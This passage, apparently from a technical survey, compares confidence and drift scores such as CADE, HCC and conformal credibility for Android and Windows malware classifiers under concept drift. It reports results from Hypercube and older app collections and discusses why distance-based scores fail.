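Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the compressed apps $i$ and $j$, and $y_{ij}$ is 0 if they belong to the same class and 1 otherwise. The first term pulls apps of the same class together, and the second pushes apps of different classes apart until the distance between them is $m$.

The drift score compares the app's distance $d_c$ from the centre of each class $c$ with the distances of that class's training apps:

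$$A=\min_c\frac{|d_c-\tilde d_c|}{\text{MAD}_c}$$

where $\tilde d_c$ is their median distance and $\text{MAD}_c$ measures their typical deviation from it. CADE flags an app if $A$ exceeds 3.5. In a class with a median distance of 2 and a typical deviation of 0.5, an app at distance 4 scores 4. So does an app exactly at the centre, because the formula uses the absolute difference.

Yang and colleagues tested CADE on 3,317 malicious apps from eight families, compressing 1,340 features to 7. They left one family at a time out of the training data and measured how well the score ranked its members ahead of other test apps. They repeated the test with network traffic, leaving out one type of attack at a time. F1 here refers to finding members of the missing class, at the best stopping point in the ranking:

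| Method | Android families | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CADE | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Transcend | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Autoencoder without the contrastive loss | 0.72 | 0.74 |

These results do not show that high dimension was the problem. The plain autoencoder compressed the apps to the same 7 numbers and did worst on the Android families, so the gain came from using class labels in training. Transcend's score in this comparison was a softmax probability, which involves no distance. Yang and colleagues show that distances to the class centres separated new families from old ones less clearly in the original 1,340 features, but irrelevant features would have the same effect.

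F1 on 20,613 Windows files fell from 0.97 with five known families to 0.87 with fifteen. New variants of the known families were often farther from their class centres than files from unknown families. These variants counted as false alarms, although an analyst might well want to see them.

Finding new families is also a different task from finding wrong predictions. Only one of Yang and colleagues' tests came closer to finding wrong predictions. They trained a malware detector on the Drebin collection, ran it on Marvin, and used each method to choose apps for labelling. After retraining with 100 labels, the detector's F1 rose from 0.70 to 0.91 with CADE's choices and to 0.71 with Transcend's. The original test of Transcend used the same two collections, and they exaggerated the drift there.

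### HCC

*Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023) introduced the system now known as HCC, which also trains an encoder with a contrastive loss. An analyst labels the new apps with the most uncertain classifications as malware or benign and assigns each a family. The system then updates its encoder.

To measure uncertainty, HCC treats the predicted label as if it were true and averages the contrastive loss between the new app and its nearest training neighbours. The score is high if nearby apps have the other label, or if apps with the same label are far away. If a malicious app lands among benign ones and HCC labels it "benign", the score is low and the wrong prediction appears reliable.

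### Sixteen confidence scores over 30 months

Herzog and colleagues compared these scores in a framework called AURORA. The October 2026 version uses 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, taken from the Hypercube collection. The researchers trained the classifiers on the 67,953 apps from 2021, set thresholds using the first half of 2022, and reported results for the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024. Each month, every classifier labelled the new apps and was then updated with the true labels of the 400 it was least certain about.

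Ten classifiers produced sixteen confidence scores, because HCC and CADE each have two scores and two other classifiers also appear in two conformal versions each. The table gives ten of the sixteen:

| Classifier and score | F1 | Excess area (points) | Errors among the 400 least certain | Failure AUROC, first and last six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD, softmax | 43.5% | 5.41 | 30.6% | 0.74, 0.62 |
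| DeepDrebin, softmax | 38.5% | 4.53 | 30.3% | 0.72, 0.65 |
| DeepDrebin, cross-conformal | 38.4% | 4.70 | 26.7% | 0.71, 0.61 |
| Random forest, class probability | 37.8% | 4.99 | 29.6% | 0.72, 0.64 |
| Drebin, margin | 30.4% | 5.18 | 29.7% | 0.67, 0.65 |
| Drebin, cross-conformal | 32.2% | 5.17 | 27.2% | 0.66, 0.63 |
| HCC, softmax | 39.1% | 5.36 | 27.4% | 0.64, 0.65 |
| HCC, neighbours | 39.1% | 7.12 | 17.2% | 0.62, 0.48 |
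| CADE, softmax | 38.3% | 7.04 | 21.4% | 0.54, 0.59 |
| CADE, distance | 38.3% | 8.20 | 18.0% | 0.56, 0.51 |

The excess area measures how far each ranking falls short of a perfect one. DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses Drebin's features, had the smallest excess area. The classifier from *DRMD* (2025), which learns both labelling and abstaining by reinforcement learning, had the highest F1. With monthly budgets of 50, 100 and 200 labels, the classifier with the highest F1 was again not the one with the smallest excess area.

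Analysts received the 400 least certain predictions each month. Even with the best score, these included less than a third of the month's errors. A random choice of 400 would have included 11.7%, so every score was useful to the analysts.

The two CADE scores rank the same predictions, so they allow a direct comparison of distance and margin. Of the 1% of predictions ranked most confident by the distance score, 16.8% were wrong, about twice the 8.1% expected from random selection. The softmax score's top 1% had an error rate of 9.5%. Predictions accepted by the distance score had a higher error rate than a random selection until coverage reached about 35%. High confidence was also unreliable for DRMD, which had an error rate of 13.0% in its top 1% of predictions and 5.5% in its top 10%.

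Over the 30 months, all the classifiers lost between 0.8 and 1.6 percentage points of F1 a month, despite the monthly updates. Thirteen of the sixteen confidence scores also became worse at ranking errors. HCC's neighbour score ended slightly below 0.5, the value for a random ranking, while its softmax score held steady on the same predictions.

Conformal scores did not slow this decay. DeepDrebin's failure AUROC fell by 0.0036 a month with softmax confidence and by 0.0051 with cross-conformal credibility. For Drebin, the monthly declines were 0.0009 and 0.0018. The conformal versions also chose different apps for labelling, so the scores alone may not account for the difference.

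### When abstaining lowers F1

Herzog and colleagues then let each classifier abstain. At the start of every month they set the threshold so that the previous six months would have averaged 400 rejections each, and measured F1 on the predictions that passed:

| Classifier and score | Change in F1 from abstaining (points) | Share of apps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin, cross-conformal | +7.0 | 11.4% |
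| Drebin, cross-conformal | +6.1 | 9.9% |
| CADE, distance | +4.2 | 12.7% |
| HCC, neighbours | +4.1 | 16.2% |
| DRMD, softmax | +0.1 | 10.3% |
| DeepDrebin, softmax | −7.4 | 9.9% |
| HCC, softmax | −13.3 | 10.2% |
| CADE, softmax | −35.5 | 23.6% |

How well a score ranks errors has little relation to how it changes the accepted predictions. CADE's distance score was the worst of the sixteen by excess area, but it improved the accepted predictions. DeepDrebin's softmax score was the best, but it made them worse.

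The explanation lies in how F1 treats the two labels. Suppose 1,000 apps include 100 malicious ones, and two scores each reject 100 predictions, 20 of them wrong. Score A rejects many apps labelled malware, and score B rejects only apps labelled benign:

| Accepted predictions | Malware caught | False alarms | Malware missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 30 | 20 | 70 | 0.40 |
| After rejection by score A | 10 | 10 | 60 | 0.22 |
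| After rejection by score B | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0.46 |

Both scores find the same number of errors, but A gives up two thirds of the detections to do so.

Softmax scores probably behave like A. *ADAPT* (2025) found that two common types of classifier gave malware lower average probabilities than benign apps, so it sets a separate threshold for each label. Credibility has a similar effect because it compares an app only with others of its predicted class, and this may explain most of the conformal gains. The rejected detections are not lost if an analyst reviews them, but F1 on the accepted predictions does not account for that review.

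CADE's loss of 35.5 points is partly an artefact of tied softmax scores. Many apps had the same score, so the threshold missed its rejection quota by a wide margin and sometimes left fewer than 20 accepted apps in a month. Ties caused fewer problems with quotas of 50 and 100 rejections, but the softmax score still lowered F1 by 8.2 and 15.2 points, while the distance score raised it by 1.3 and 2.2 points.

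The neighbour score's gain also depends on how many apps it rejects. With a threshold fixed in early 2022, the gain was 14.6 points, but the score rejected 38% of all apps, which made it unusable for an operator with a fixed number of analysts. Adjusting the threshold monthly reduced both the gain and the share of apps rejected.

### Older Android collections

The decline on Hypercube is not typical of earlier data. Herzog and colleagues ran five of the methods on three older collections, again with 400 labels a month. For DeepDrebin with softmax confidence, the results were:

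| Collection | Months reported | F1 | Change in F1 per month (points) | Change in F1 from abstaining (points) | Failure AUROC, first and last six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APIGraph, 2013–2018 | 65 | 92.8% | +0.08 | +3.3 | 0.86, 0.90 |
| Transcendent, 2015–2018 | 35 | 89.9% | 0.00 | +4.5 | 0.88, 0.72 |
| AndroZoo, 2020–2021 | 17 | 69.7% | +1.87 | +11.0 | 0.78, 0.75 |
| Hypercube, 2022–2024 | 30 | 38.5% | −1.23 | −7.4 | 0.72, 0.65 |

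Both the apps and the training procedures differed. On the older collections, DeepDrebin was retrained from scratch every month, while on Hypercube its existing weights were updated with at most the latest 5,000 labelled apps. Hypercube's malware and benign apps also come from the same market. If those in an older collection came from different places, a classifier could do well by recognising the source.

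A malware classifier's confidence can become worse at separating correct predictions from wrong ones even when its F1 holds steady or rises. On the Transcendent apps, DeepDrebin's F1 did not change while its failure AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.72. On AndroZoo with 50 labels a month, F1 rose by 1.8 points a month while failure AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.46, so by the end wrong predictions tended to have higher confidence than correct ones.

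On APIGraph, CADE's distance score ranked errors better than its softmax score, which had a failure AUROC of about 0.3. But the distance score did not raise F1 on accepted predictions in any of the older collections, and on APIGraph it lowered F1 by up to 16.9 points. HCC's neighbour score lost its ranking ability on Hypercube, but on AndroZoo both it and HCC's softmax score improved from 0.78 to 0.82.

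Retraining helped more than any of these scores did. On the Transcendent apps, Drebin's average F1 was below 0.5 when Barbero and colleagues tested it without updates, and 0.83 when Herzog and colleagues retrained it with 400 labels a month.

### Windows files and other recent work

In *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts*, Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob (2025) tested classifier confidence on Windows programs described by 2,381 features. They combined an ensemble of ten neural networks with a tree-based classifier and trained on files from 2017 and 2018. On files from August 2019 to September 2020, F1 was still 99.1%, so time alone did little harm.

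The classifier did much worse on packed files, in which the code is compressed or disguised. Accuracy fell to 72.2%, and the classifier caught only 71.2% of the malware. Most of these files were no newer than the training data, so this test measures the effect of a change in file type, not of years of drift. The published table also lists the F1 score as 72.2%, the same as the accuracy, but the stated precision and recall imply an F1 of about 83%.

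On the packed files, conformal rejection based on class probability accepted 22.8% of the wrong predictions. Using the ensemble's uncertainty as the nonconformity score reduced this to 16%. The improvement did not require measuring distance to the training data. It is consistent with the image tests, in which ensembles remained among the best at ranking errors under corruption.

*LFreeDA* (2025) adapts a Windows malware detector to new files without fresh labels by treating some of the detector's own predictions as true. A confident prediction can still be wrong and corrupt the training data. The method therefore keeps a file only if it has a high margin score, which measures confidence, and a distance check places it among the typical members of its predicted class. Using both conditions worked better than using confidence alone.

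Drift alarms for whole batches of files may be easier to build than rankings of individual predictions. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and Potika (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, tested three drift detectors, including the kernel two-sample test. Classifiers retrained only after an alarm were about as accurate as those retrained on a fixed schedule, and needed fewer retrainings. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) describes a different method that compares the decision rules classifiers learn from successive periods. An analyst can also see from the changed rules which features have shifted.

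*Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) describes Transcend as less prone than classifier confidence to overconfident predictions on drifted files. The Hypercube results support this only for the most trusted predictions. Among the top 10%, DeepDrebin's error rate was 3.4% with cross-conformal credibility and 3.8% with softmax confidence. Among the top half, it was 5.1% with credibility and 4.6% with softmax confidence.

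### Other explanations for CADE's errors

CADE's failure on Hypercube does not demonstrate distance concentration, even though the apps have 10,000 features. CADE measures distance after compressing the features, which left only 7 dimensions in the original experiments, so concentration among the raw features cannot directly affect the distances it computes.

The pattern of errors does not fit concentration either. Concentration combined with irrelevant features pushes a ranking towards randomness, which would make the most trusted predictions wrong about 8% of the time. They were wrong 16.8% of the time, so wrong predictions were over-represented among apps at typical distances from a class centre.

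Distance scores may fail to flag new malware as unusual because the encoder places it among benign apps. This can happen when the two share most of their features or when feature collapse has removed the differences between them.

Alternatively, the score may mix the two labels badly. Suppose half of the apps the classifier labels malware are benign, and 5% of those it labels benign are malware. If apps labelled malware make up 26% of the most trusted predictions, about 17% of these predictions are wrong, even if the score ranks apps at random within each label. The risk-coverage curves combine both labels, so they cannot separate this explanation from the first.

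Margin scores also failed on these apps, though less badly. About 70% of the errors fell outside the 400 least certain predictions as ranked by DeepDrebin's softmax confidence, which does not measure distance to the training data. Both margin and distance scores would be unreliable for malware that resembles benign software in the features a classifier relies on.

The number of features also stayed the same while results changed. The Windows detector used 2,381 features both for the newer files, where it almost never failed, and for the packed ones, where it missed more than a quarter of the malware. None of these studies measured relative contrast over time or varied the number of features on otherwise identical data, so concentration may still have made a smaller contribution.
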